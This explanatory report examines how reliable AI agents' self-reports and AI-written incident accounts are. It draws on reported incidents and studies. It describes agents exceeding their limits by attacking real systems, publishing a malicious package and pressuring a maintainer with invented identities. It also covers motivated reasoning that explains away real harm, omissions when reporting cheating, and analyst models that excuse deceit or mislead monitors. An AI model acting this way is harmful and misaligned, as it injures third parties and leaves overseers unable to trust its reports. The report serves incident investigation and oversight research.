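If an investigator had asked at action 80, the model would usually have admitted that it might be affecting real systems, but it would almost never have admitted this while publishing the package. Admissions jumped after the second compaction, which is odd because the model had already published the package by then and its situation was no more obviously real. Its answer evidently depended in part on how the summary described the situation.

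Anthropic also found that the wording of a question affected the model's answer. "What's going on?" often got a different response from "Are you connected to the real internet?" The clearest example comes from a third incident, in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as its fictional target. Asked whether it was authorised to access the system, the model said yes in 75% of samples and was unsure in the rest. When the researchers then asked who exactly had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model acknowledged in every sample that its actions were not permitted. In one reply it listed what it should not have done, including a request that had probably deleted a real user's record.

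That second reply, which reads like a full confession, is correct that Opus 4.7 lacked permission, but it doesn't show that the model knew this during the attack. The follow-up question contained the considerations that the model had failed to raise itself. In reruns of key moments, questions about ownership or authorisation appeared in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time.

Models differ in how often they admit bias when asked leading questions. When the researchers suggested to the internal research model that it had explained away signs of a real internet, it at least partly conceded the bias in every response. Mythos 5, asked about bias just after the decisive step in its own transcript, admitted it only about 23% of the time. A ready admission may therefore reflect a model's general willingness to concede as much as its knowledge of the case.

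### Answers and actions in the AISI incident

AISI had the same difficulty with the same model. In July, it gave seven models a security challenge in 122 runs, with internet access deliberately switched on and the developers' filters against cyberattacks switched off. AISI counted 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in 10 runs. Two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 came from Mythos 5. Mythos 5 took these actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

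In the worst of them, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. In its reasoning, the model had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

For their follow-up study, Järviniemi and colleagues added as many as 16 clarifications to the summary from which the model continued. Examples were that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that the traffic was reaching the live public internet and that the attack would affect real people. Starting from each edited summary, they let the model continue the task for up to 50 turns with simulated tools and, separately, asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

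After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in every run, either by preparing for it or by carrying it out. When the researchers added a section headed with an instruction not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

The instances that said the action would hurt someone were separate from the ones that continued the task, which were never asked. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the attacking runs in the study contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In many of the other runs, the model may have judged the action harmful only in the sense that it would have said so if asked. For those runs, "I knew it would harm people" would overstate the model's reasoning, but "I had no way of knowing" would be just as wrong.

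Five of the six other models showed a similar gap between their answers and their behaviour, but its size depended on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether a real person would be harmed, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

The explanations were often poor. The team listed 15 arguments that it considered plainly invalid, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model the team tested. The most common, which appeared in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the maintainer must be simulated because the project kept a file for Anthropic's coding assistant. Real people who use the assistant have such files too. In 12% of answers, the model treated dates in 2026 as a sign that the world was fake, although it was 2026. Every invalid argument the researchers saw favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was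 simulated.

Random mistakes should fall on both sides. Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches the conclusion that lets it finish the task acceptably. They suspect that training rewarded this, but they did not have enough information about Anthropic's training to test the idea. They also had to use simulated tools, and the models sometimes noticed that the tools were simulated.

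In Anthropic's experiment, a single flat statement that the target was real stopped Mythos 5's original plan, but in AISI's, 16 clarifications did not. Placement may partly explain the difference. Anthropic's statement was in the latest tool output, while AISI's clarifications were scattered through a long summary of work already under way, which the model would tend to continue.

### What a report leaves out

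An account can also mislead by omission, even if every statement in it is true. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined earlier security tests for actions that were out of scope or against the rules. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026), AISI ran each of five models 475 times and detected cheating in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. When researchers asked afterwards about prohibited or suspicious actions, the models didn't consistently mention what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

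In some answers, the model described the action correctly but said it was allowed. AISI accepts that the model may have misunderstood the rules. An operator can still judge the action from such an answer, but not from one that omits it. The chain of thought did not reliably supply the missing information, because the models often cheated without reasoning about doing so, and Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action in question.

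### Self-reports as leads

Anthropic still trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers more than its other methods because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. The results of reruns and of tools that look inside a model depend heavily on technical details and leave more room for interpretation. For example, a model rerun on an edited transcript may behave differently only because the edit looks unnatural.

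This argument concerns the people reading the evidence and does not make the reports any more truthful. It is still fair, because an investigator can misread an unfamiliar instrument as easily as a model can misdescribe itself. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly admit that it is unclear how to verify what the models wrote, but that they could not have analysed the incident at all without the chain of thought.

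A self-report is most useful when it suggests a testable cause. Opus 4.7 had said that its target was a real company and that it was authorised to attack it. If that account was accurate, further proof that the company was real should make no difference, while signs that the attack was unauthorised should stop the model. Anthropic tested both. With the transcript unmodified, the model interacted with the company's system in about 69% of reruns. Adding a registration record for a years-old business left the rate at about 67%. A banner on the site forbidding access cut it to about 23%, most of which was only reading, and a note from the operator forbidding access cut it to zero.

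Opus 4.7's stated reason predicted what the model would do, so it passed the kind of test that Mythos 5's had mostly failed. It was still a bad reason, because nobody had authorised the attack.

The engineer in the hotel case could use "I mistook the live database for the test copy" in the same way. It points to the settings file at step 8 and the guess at step 11. If Model A is still available, the engineer can restore the context from just before the deletion, connect the agent to harmless copies of both databases and clearly label which one is live. If the agent then stops, its explanation has some support. If it empties the copy labeled live anyway, the explanation was wrong, and clearer labels would not have saved the reservations.

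## Ownership: when a model says it did something

A model makes an ownership claim when it says that an action, idea or mistake was its own. "I mistook the live database for the test copy" gives a reason for the deletion and also claims the mistake. The ownership claim can be wrong even if the rest of the account is right. For example, Model B could describe the coder's confusion accurately but wrongly attribute it to itself by writing "I".

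### What would make "I did it" true

Whether a model can truthfully say "I issued the coder's command" depends on what "I" refers to. Any copy of Model A could say it truthfully if "I" means the weights, but only the copy that issued the command could if "I" means the instance. An investigator can check the claim under either reading against a record that identifies the model and the session.

If "I" means the conversation, a model's claim that it did something is true as long as the action happened earlier in the same thread. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* explains Chalmers's version of this view by comparing the speaker to an online shopping cart, which works reliably although no single machine holds it. A conversation can also pass through a series of running copies of the model, each of which receives the earlier text. Chalmers suggests that if the persona stays consistent enough,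 the series can amount to one lasting speaker. The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects this move, which he identifies with Derek Parfit's account of personal identity in terms of psychological continuity.

On the loosest reading, "I" means the product's persona, such as the character users know as "Claude". Any model presenting that character could then truthfully claim what any other had done, so an investigator would learn very little from the claim. *This Is So Claude!* mentions a list of six possible meanings, including the whole system around a model, and *The Artificial Self* argues that many ways of drawing the boundary of "I" are coherent.

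The table applies the four readings to someone who says "I deleted the reservations" in a version of the hotel case.

| Speaker | Weights | Instance | Conversation | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model B, switched into the coder's session afterwards | False | False | True, unless a change of model ends the speaker | True if both models present the same character |
| The planner, as lead agent, speaking for the coder | True | False | False, because the coder had its own context | True |
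| The coder, after compaction | True | True if an instance survives the replacement of its context | True | True |

Model B's claim sounds natural because the user sees one continuous chat, but Model B took no part in the deletion.

The planner's case is different because it did contribute. It could write, "I asked for the bookings database to be emptied and left out the word 'test'; the coder then deleted the live one." That sentence is true on all four readings, and it shows the division of work that "I deleted it" hides.

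When more agents are involved, there may be none left to claim an action as its own. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a home assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection and also consults other companies' models. Months later the FBI arrives because the network has been using a defence contractor's access point. The owner asks the assistant to investigate. It traces one decision to a copy with a particular build number, but no agent claims that copy, and some of the other agents involved no longer exist.

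### Wrong about who, or wrong about why

False ownership means claiming something that another agent or person did, and false denial means disowning something the speaker did. A model can also be right that it acted but invent the reason. Experiments on self-reports show how often stated reasons are false, but a false reason doesn't make the ownership claim false.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an unusually clear case of an invented history. The researchers showed models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly. The models made no hidden choice. Every run that reached this point had the same transcript and therefore the same internal state, yet the models' later answers were spread across all ten options. When the researchers instead wrote a particular secret choice into the context, the models gave it about 99.9% of the answer probability,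 so they were able to keep a secret choice when they were given one.

Once a model had named an option, it gave explanations that fitted that option. If it had named seven, "I said seven" would be true, but "I picked seven at the start because I liked it" would describe a decision that never took place. An agent that explains when it "decided" to run a command may also be describing a decision that never took place.

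### Words put in Claude's mouth

To own or disown something correctly, a model needs some way to tell its own output from text someone else put in its place. A programmer can write a line, called a prefill, into the model's side of the conversation.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used prefills to test what Claude models rely on when they accept or reject a line as theirs. The model read a sentence and had to give the word that came to mind, but the experimenter first filled in a random word, such as "bread", as its answer. When the experimenter then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident, Claude usually said it was an accident.

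Claude Opus 4.1 could have disowned the word "bread" just by noticing that it didn't fit the sentence. To find out whether the model was also consulting its earlier internal state, Lindsey changed that state and left the text alone. As a model reads, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. Lindsey had recorded the pattern of activations associated with the concept of bread, and added it to the model's activations on the original sentence, before the point where "bread" appeared. The model now accepted the word as intentional and made up an explanation of why bread had come to mind.

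Lindsey repeated the test with 50 random pairs of sentence and word, using Claude Sonnet 4 to sort the answers, and counted how often the model called the word an accident. The model did so significantly less often when Lindsey added the pattern for the matching concept. The effect was strongest when he added it slightly past the middle of the model's layers.

Several controls make the result more convincing. Lindsey added the pattern for an unrelated word to check whether any disturbance would have the same effect. Adding the right pattern later, while the model was reading the question about intent, did not have a similar effect. Lindsey also tested whether the model could still copy out the sentence, in case the added pattern had overwritten what it read.

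The model's judgment of ownership therefore drew at least partly on activations from before the inserted word. That is better than guessing from the text, but the model is checking roughly whether it was about to say the word. If it wrongly concludes that it was, it claims the word as its own and invents a reason for it. Its acceptance of inserted words was also less firm than the count indicates. In the bread example, the model backed away from its own explanation as too bizarre, and Lindsey did not count such retreats as apologies.

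Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly, but Lindsey stresses that failures of introspection remain the norm. The test covered only a single word from the previous turn, so the result may not carry over to a delete command issued among many other actions in a long run. A successor such as Model B would be in a worse position, since at best it could check whether it would have written the command itself.

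### Choice blindness

People also accept choices they didn't make. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. Each participant saw 15 pairs, and on three of them the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

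Participants noticed the switch at once in only 46 of 354 switched trials, or 13%. Including trials where they said afterwards that they had noticed, the figure was at most 26%. Raters who did not know which trials were switched found the explanations for switched faces just as detailed, emotional and confident as those for real choices. Some participants cited features that only the face in their hand had. Others gave a reason that fitted only the face they had originally picked. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

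Claude usually disowned the inserted word, but this doesn't show that it does better than people, because the questions differed. Lindsey's question offered "accident" as an answer, whereas the participants were asked why they had chosen a face, which assumes that they chose it. An engineer who asks an agent "Why did you delete the database?" likewise assumes that the agent chose to delete it.

When nobody asks, models rarely say that their text has been altered. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, had 19 openly available models answer simple factual questions and replaced each "the" with an unrelated word as the models wrote. Each model completed 10,100 trials. After a swap, all 19 became measurably less certain of what came next, but fewer than 0.1% of replies stated that a word had been substituted.

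Most replies became incoherent, but in a few the model treated the intruding word as its own. One model, asked how many days are in a week, found "Rowboat" in its answer and wrote that it had meant to say "That's all!", adding "My mistake!" Another explained an odd word by writing that it had been trying to be playful. A third blamed a typo in the user's question. Cetoli did not count how often models took the blame, so these are only examples. The models were much smaller than the leading ones, and some ran in compressed form.

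### Recognising its own writing

Outside such manipulations, a model may still process its own writing differently from other text. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this through entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token:

H = −Σ pᵥ log pᵥ

Here pᵥ is the probability the model gives to token v. Entropy is zero when the model gives all the probability to one token, and higher when it spreads the probability over many tokens.

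Five models answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read all the answers, including its own. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own text. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and grew with size, reaching 0.1 to 0.4 units of entropy at about 70 billion.

The gap also depended on post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Llama 3.1 70B showed no gap before post-training. In OLMo-3, the gap appeared after the first stage of post-training, but only when the text was in the assistant's turn. Later stages extended it to other positions.

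This recognition depends on the model's weights. When the researchers told all five models to write as pirates, each still had its lowest entropy on its own text. Persona also matters, since a model's entropy rose when it read text it had written under a different persona. In the hotel case, however, the planner, coder and checker are all Model A with the same general character, so low entropy could suggest that Model A wrote a passage but would not help establish which instance did.

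Low entropy is also different from saying "I wrote that". The researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B directly whether someone had inserted the start of its answer. In five subject areas where short insertions reliably triggered detection, it put the probability of an insertion between 56% and 99%. They then replaced the model's stored activations for the question with those for a question that suited the inserted text. For an insertion about haggis, for instance, they replaced the activations for "Think of a food" with those for "Describe haggis". The probability fell to 16% in one area and below 1% in the others.

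In the reverse swap, the model answered freely, the researchers then altered its stored activations for the question, and the model falsely reported that its answer had been inserted. The researchers produced this error in all eight areas they tried, though in some areas the swap had to come at the right time.

Changing only the part of the activations linked to surprise did not affect these verdicts, so the explicit answer relies on a different mechanism from the drop in entropy. A model could therefore process a passage as its own and still deny writing it. How either mechanism works in an agent run is unknown, because the experiments used short, simple prompts, while an agent's transcript mixes the model's words with files and tool results.

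### After compaction

Compaction removes much of what these checks depend on, because the model then learns what it did from the summary, much as another reader would.

The coder could still truthfully say "I deleted the reservations" if "I" means its weights or the conversation. But if the summary recorded only "database emptied", without naming the agent responsible, any agent that continued from it might say that it had emptied the database. If the summary left the deletion out, the coder might deny it in good faith, as an agent in the Hugging Face incident could have done after a container reset.

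Mythos 5's admissions of real-world impact jumped after its second compaction. Anthropic notes the jump but doesn't explain it. The weights stayed the same throughout, so the new summary is the obvious explanation, although the questions also came at different stages of the attack, which may also have affected the answers.

An investigator should therefore ask for the summary as well as the agent's answer.

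### Whose idea was it?

Ownership claims also cover ideas, which can matter as much as the command. Suppose the engineer had told the coder that the settings file pointed to the test copy. If the coder later wrote "I assumed the settings file was safe", that account would leave out the engineer's part in the mistake.

*XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added confident but misleading user advice to existing tests of AI agents. In software repair tests, for example, the user might point to the wrong part of the code. Across five models and six sets of tests, the advice reduced scores by as much as 46.7%.

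For the software repairs, they also examined who got the credit for the bad advice. They used a model to pick out statements that attributed an idea to someone, such as "I think" or "the user suggested", and then had a model decide whether each statement concerned the misleading advice. Since an agent could arrive at the same wrong idea independently, they ran the same analysis on tasks without added advice as a baseline.

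In both models analysed, agents presented the advice as their own idea more than twice as often when it was present. In one case the user had written, "I think we should update the stack method", and the agent wrote, "My gut feeling is that the issue lies within the stack method itself."

Coincidence is unlikely to explain the whole increase over the baseline. But the increase doesn't show that the agent had lost track of where the idea came from, because "my gut feeling" may just be a common way to begin a line of reasoning. Either way, anyone who searched the chain of thought for the origin of the mistake without reading the user's request would blame the agent.

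The label can also affect what a model does next. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model tended to stick to an earlier answer it could see, but this bias mostly disappeared when the researchers said that a different model had given the answer. An agent that adopts a user's bad idea as its own might therefore keep it longer, although neither study tested this combination. Leniency towards its own work also causes problems when a model judges fault.

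### When responsibility is at stake

*VirtualCrime* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the stakes of the question change what a model will acknowledge. Eight models played criminals in a text simulation. After each completed run, the researchers gave the model its own action log and asked whether the log showed it taking all, some or none of three listed actions.

They introduced the question in six ways. Two introductions made no claim about reality, two said that a user had carried out the model's output in the real world, and two said this and added that complete records and evidence existed. One of each pair also said that responsibility depended on whether the user had directed the plan or the model had initiated it.

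Six of the eight models acknowledged all three actions in 88–100% of runs under every framing and never refused to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much more sensitive:

| Framing | Acknowledged all three actions | Refused to answer |
|---|---|---|
| No claim about reality or responsibility | 87.5% | 4.5% |
| Real-world use, complete evidence and responsibility at stake | 6.2% | 73.2% |

Merely mentioning responsibility lowered Sonnet's acknowledgements by 52.7 percentage points, even though the log had not changed. Sonnet almost never rated the claim of real-world use as credible, so a belief that it had caused real harm probably doesn't explain the drop. It may have treated the question as a trap, or as a request it had learned to avoid.

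Claude Haiku 4.5 refused in 91.8% of runs even without an added claim. It refused in the same way when the researchers gave it other models' logs, which suggests it was reacting to the criminal content rather than protecting itself.

A refusal leaves a gap in the account but, unlike a false denial, adds nothing false to it. The steady answers of the other six models also deserve some caution, because they were asked what a log in front of them showed, which a model can answer by reading, with no memory of the run. All eight models are also well behind the current ones. The modest practical lesson for an investigator is to ask which actions the log contains before mentioning blame, and to keep the exact wording of the question with the answer.

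### Do the same weights make the same agent?

If instances with the same weights are always the same agent, much of this difficulty disappears. The planner could say "I deleted it" because the coder would be the same agent working elsewhere.

A serious argument for this is that the weights determine how a model responds to a given context, and every instance of Model A has the same weights. If the planner were given the same text as the coder, it would be as likely to issue the same command. The instances differ only in their circumstances, as one person's circumstances differ from day to day. The weights also remain after an instance ends, so a developer can still test and retrain them.

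The best objection is that an agent needs a reasonably unified set of knowledge and aims, and copies running at the same time may not have one. Arbel and colleagues point out that a cluster of copies may share goals, compete or do some of both, and conclude that the boundaries of an agent don't reliably match those of a model, an instance or a thread. Copies of Mythos 5 have disagreed in practice. Separate instances usually recognised the signs of a real system that the original instance had explained away or ignored. If they were all one agent, that agent both recognised and failed to recognise the real internet from the same evidence.

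A defender can reply that people are inconsistent too. Someone may see a danger when calm and overlook it under pressure, and nobody concludes that two people were involved. This reply works well for dispositions but less well for knowledge. A person can usually be reminded of what they knew earlier, but the planner cannot use what the coder read in the settings file unless the harness passes it on.

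The engineer should therefore examine the weights to judge whether the deletion could happen again, and the instance to learn what information the actor had. If Model A tends to guess which database is live, the engineer has reason to withhold the broad credential from the planner and the checker too, even though neither issued the command.

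## Accounts written by a different model

An acting model can misjudge its own conduct, so an operator may ask a different model to write the account. The acting model has something at stake, or at least tends to interpret the evidence in favour of what it has already done. A model that took no part has no actions of its own to justify, so its account should be more reliable. People reason the same way when they want an outside body, rather than the company involved, to investigate an accident.

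Mythos 5's explanations are good evidence that an acting model can be biased, but it is much less clear that another model is free of the bias. A narrating model usually has only the transcript, much of which is the acting model's own explanation of what it was doing, whereas an accident investigator can examine wreckage and interview witnesses. The narrating model may also have had similar training to the acting model. Even an unbiased narrator can miss things or make them up.

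### How AI agents investigated the Hugging Face attack

Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of METR's analysis of the Hugging Face attack, and many of them directed large groups of sub-agents. The work used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI, and the agents wrote well over a thousand pages.

Much of the work followed the same steps. Sol read every transcript in pieces, looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans. For each relevant entry, it explained what was happening and rated its importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, went back to some transcripts, and wrote up its conclusions with the most notable cases. The investigators read these documents and checked what they could by hand. They ran 12 such sweeps over the full set of transcripts, but did not have time to read much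 of the analysis for three of them.

A model had usually described an event twice before a human read about it. If Sol did not pick out an event, a human would probably never read about it.

Some of the errors were plain mistakes. An analysis agent left a lot of data out of an early figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another agent compared two sets of transcripts and reported differences that did not exist. A third, told to look for anything interesting, made many claims that did not hold up when the investigators checked them, though it also found real conflicts between the acting agents.

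Searches missed things too. An analysis agent searched an early set of transcripts for the writers of 15 messages about the attack and found three. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and found six. An early sweep for deception also missed the falsified tool calls, which the investigators discovered only in follow-up work.

METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors, though nobody analysed the same transcripts by hand for comparison. This view is consistent with METR's earlier frontier risk report of May 2026, which found that agents had significantly worse judgment and reliability than human experts. Better prompts helped somewhat.

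The agents did better at helping to write the method for estimating the missing times, a task with answers that the investigators could check. The investigators tested the method by repeatedly hiding a known time and comparing it with the estimate. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off, and the tests mostly covered stretches where known times were close together. No comparable test exists for whether an agent was being deceitful, because there is no known answer to hide.

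### The malicious pull request

An attacker used stolen credentials to propose a disguised change to Hugging Face's code through a pull request, which includes a title and description for reviewers. The title was "Draft: CI diagnostics" (CI is the automated testing that software projects run on proposed changes). The description called the change temporary network diagnostics and asked reviewers not to merge it.

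The Sol agent that wrote up this episode did not clearly state that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive, and METR calls its analysis substantially misleading. The investigators then had another analysis agent review the episode, and it thought the original write-up might have overstated the concern. It argued that the acting agent had approval from the other agents on the message board and, as far as it knew, might have had approval from the codebase's owner.

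Neither point is much of a defence. The other agents on the board were taking part in the attack and had no authority over Hugging Face's code. An agent that believed it had the owner's permission would also have had little reason to use stolen credentials and disguise the change. The reviewer treated the board as a source of permission, as many of the attackers did.

METR found that Sol would often "uncritically adopt the perspective" of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators did not see either analyst state a plain falsehood, so this kind of error is hard to catch by checking facts. Another analysis agent did the review that was meant as a safeguard, but it worked from the same evidence, so agreement between the two would have added little.

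In another case, an acting agent considered loading its code a different way because it would look less suspicious. An analysis agent played this down, arguing that the acting agent was worried about an automated filter, not a person. That may have been right, but a reader who has seen Sol excuse the pull request has less reason to accept its innocent reading of an ambiguous line.

The pull request also affects one of the investigation's main findings, that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. In its public summary, METR cites a malicious pull request with a misleading description as representative of the most severe cases it found. A Sol analyst had therefore understated the deceit in one of the clearest known examples. If Sol similarly understated other cases, it may have rated them low, and the investigators would have been less likely to see them.

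The finding may still be correct. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression, and the acting agents were frank in their reasoning about other misconduct. METR itself says its scans cannot rule out stronger examples, especially if there were only a few.

### When the analyst was also a participant

Sol was also one of the attackers, but it accounted for only about 5% of the agents. For most transcripts, it was therefore narrating the actions of a different model from the same company.

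METR could not rule out that Sol lied or deliberately gave a misleading picture. The investigators noticed no specific lie, but they are not confident that they would have caught one. They add that reading about agents colluding might have made Sol more likely to think of colluding itself.

Several of the known errors look more like incompetence than deceit. Leaving data out of a figure or inventing differences between two datasets did not help the attackers. The sympathetic interpretations did favour them, but those could come from deceit, from similar training or from reading a long transcript written from the attackers' point of view. Readers cannot tell which from the write-ups alone.

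Using another company's model would make collusion less likely and remove some of the shared training. The narrator would still have to read the same text, which can mislead a model that took no part in the events.

### A monitor misled by the actor's reasoning

After its own incidents, Anthropic tested whether its monitoring would have caught them. One of its monitors uses Claude Opus 4.8 to read stored transcripts, and a filter then reviews what it flags. In the transcript where Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the real PyPI, this monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated and the activity permitted.

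The researchers then removed the acting model's reasoning and left only the user messages, tool calls and tool results. The monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. Since the monitor and the actions were the same in both tests, the reasoning must account for most of the difference.

Separate copies of Mythos 5 had mostly recognised the same tool results as real when they saw them without the actor's reasoning. Their task differed from that of the monitor, which was looking for dangerous conduct, but the comparison suggests that what a narrator reads may matter more than which model it is.

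Always hiding the reasoning would cause other failures. When an internal research model broke into outside systems, the same monitor caught it only because the model's reasoning described the harm. The monitor flagged none of the tool calls or results, perhaps because they did not clearly show that anyone had been harmed. An investigator can instead run the narrator both with and without the reasoning and read the passages where the two accounts differ. For Mythos 5, an investigator would easily have noticed the difference between 1% and 50%.

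The account also depends on which model writes it. Anthropic placed nine models at decisive points in three of the incident transcripts and asked each whether the reasoning so far had been biased. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 answered yes almost every time. On the internal research model's transcript, Opus 4.8, the model used for the monitor, answered yes about 37% of the time.

In this test, the models answered as though they had written the transcript themselves, so they were not quite outside narrators. But two operators who gave the same record to different models could easily get opposite accounts of whether the actor had reasoned fairly.

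### Five kinds of error

An account can leave something out, invent something, adopt the actor's point of view, connect events that the record does not connect, or emphasize the wrong things. The table shows how each error might look in an account of the invented hotel run.

| Kind of error | In the account | In the record |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | No mention of the settings file | The coder opened it at step 8 and found the live address |
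| Invented detail | "The coder asked the engineer to confirm the target" | No such message |
| Borrowed viewpoint | "The coder emptied the test copy, which turned out to hold live bookings" | The server log names the live database |
| False coherence | "The coder chose the live database because the planner left out the word 'test'" | Both events, but nothing that shows one caused the other |
| Misplaced emphasis | Two pages on the checker's work and one line on the deletion | The checker confirmed only that the command had run and the database was empty |

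An investigator has to start from the record to find omissions, because everything in an account may be true even if it leaves something out. The investigator can draw entries at random, or take them from a log the agent did not write, and check whether the account covers them. It also helps to ask whether anything prevented the narrator from describing part of the run. OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks at first interfered with METR's analysis agents, and the investigators say that being able to use Sol without the filters was crucial.

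Invented details are easier to find if the narrator has to cite an entry for every claim, because a person can then open the entry and look. *DeepFaith* (2026) measured how much grounding in evidence helps. The researchers examined 200 reports on multi-stage computer intrusions and compared several ways of producing them:

| Method | Rate of invented events |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 21.4% |
| Prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning | 15.8% |
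| Evidence supplied and claims verified | 6.1% |
| Fixed template | 5.2% |

The template invented the least but missed critical evidence at a rate of 22.5%. An investigator who measured only invention would have chosen it and lost important facts. More reasoning does not always help either. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026), which tested 28 models on conversations rather than agent runs, the models that reasoned explicitly wrote more complete summaries but were at greater risk of inventing things.

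Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, built citation into the process. Their system divides the agent's goal into separate requirements and asks three yes-or-no questions about each one at every step:

- β: did the agent's next action treat the requirement as settled?
- ε_int: did the agent's own words or inputs support it?
- ε_ext: did anything returned by the environment support it?

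Ordinary code rejects any "yes" that doesn't point to a specific entry. A model then writes the narrative from the resulting report, not directly from the transcript. Both human and AI evaluators judged these narratives more faithful and more complete than ones from a model simply asked to explain the run.

In the hotel case, one requirement would be that the database is the test copy. The coder acted as though it was, so β = 1. If the system accepts "this is probably the test copy" as support, ε_int = 1. The settings file gave the live address, so ε_ext = 0. Vineis and colleagues call this combination "self grounded" and count it as a case where behaviour matches the available evidence. The label would help an engineer who understood that the only support came from the agent, but someone looking only for reported mismatches would miss the central mistake.

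Requiring citations does little to stop a narrator from adopting the actor's viewpoint, since an account of the pull request could cite every entry correctly and still excuse the deceit. Comparing accounts written with and without the actor's reasoning is a better check. An investigator can also have the narrator describe the event from the point of view of the person it affected. For example, Hugging Face's staff would not have cared that the message board had approved the change.

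False coherence often begins when a guess is written up as fact. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) examined 15 failed cases in which a small model had summarised the work so far, and found a 66.7% rate of definite language about uncertain matters. Agents that worked from such summaries were more willing to answer and less often right. The sample is tiny, but this fault is easy to check for by comparing each firm statement in the account with the original to see whether it was hedged there.

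The order of events and their causes also need separate checks, because a narrator can get one right and the other wrong. *SLS-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models summarise incident logs, has separate criteria for the timeline and the diagnosis. Timestamps can show that a sequence is impossible. One of METR's classifiers placed a case of transcript tampering before the message board existed, which led the investigators to doubt it. To check causes, an investigator can ask the narrator for another explanation that fits the same entries. If that explanation is convincing, the record does not establish the original one.

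An account may include everything that matters but put the important parts where nobody reads them. METR's analysis agents, for example, often failed to highlight the most important findings in their thousand pages. To check for misplaced emphasis, a person can rate the importance of a random sample of events without seeing the narrator's ratings, then compare the two sets of ratings.

### How well models read long runs

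Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether models notice what matters in a long agent run. They used 100 real programming sessions in which the user had objected to something the agent decided on its own, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. A model received the session up to the objection and had to identify the decision the user should have checked and the evidence for it.

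GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.48 for identifying these decisions, and none of the eight models scored above 0.52. The scores may be somewhat harsh, because one user's objection determined the right answer and a session can contain other decisions worth checking. But human reviewers confirmed that the evidence was already there when the user objected.

Sun and colleagues also tried using ordinary code to group the evidence before the model read it, so that each action appeared with the request it served and the response that followed. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 0.38 to 0.48, but Sol's barely changed.

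Models do better when they are told exactly what to look for. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) had three people label each of 200 cases from programming agents and compared their labels with those of three AI judges. The judges agreed well with people on narrow questions, such as whether the agent had left its environment intact. They struggled to decide whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action through a long log. All three judges were older than Sol.

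*AlphaDiana* (2026) reports the best result for an AI reader. Sol and two people separately labelled errors in stored agent runs, using a list of 17 types. Sol agreed with the people on 88.0% of decisions, slightly more than the 86.8% on which the people agreed with each other. Most of these decisions were probably easy, with the error absent. On a score that counts only errors marked as present, where 1 means perfect agreement, Sol's agreement with the people was 0.61, compared with 0.55 between the two people.

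Sol therefore agreed with a person about as well as another person did. However, two people often disagreed about which errors were present, so the human labels were not a very firm standard. A fixed list also means the reader doesn't have to decide what belongs in the account, which is the hardest part of writing one. This probably explains why the same model could match people in one study and disappoint investigators in another.

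A narrator may also inherit errors from summaries the acting model wrote during the run. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) looked for statements about permissions that the record contradicted. In one example, the agent's summary turned a rejected request in the record into a general rule that such actions needed approval. An investigator who trusted the summary might blame the agent for breaking a rule that never existed.

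When small open models wrote summaries on invented tasks, AI readers confirmed a false restriction in 1.2–2.4% of the summaries and a false permission in 0.1–1.3%. The readers checked only summaries that an automatic rule had flagged, so the true rates may be higher. The paper also reports OpenAI's finding that, during training, 2.15% of one OpenAI model's summaries and 0.27% of another's contained instructions to hide failures or invent missing data.

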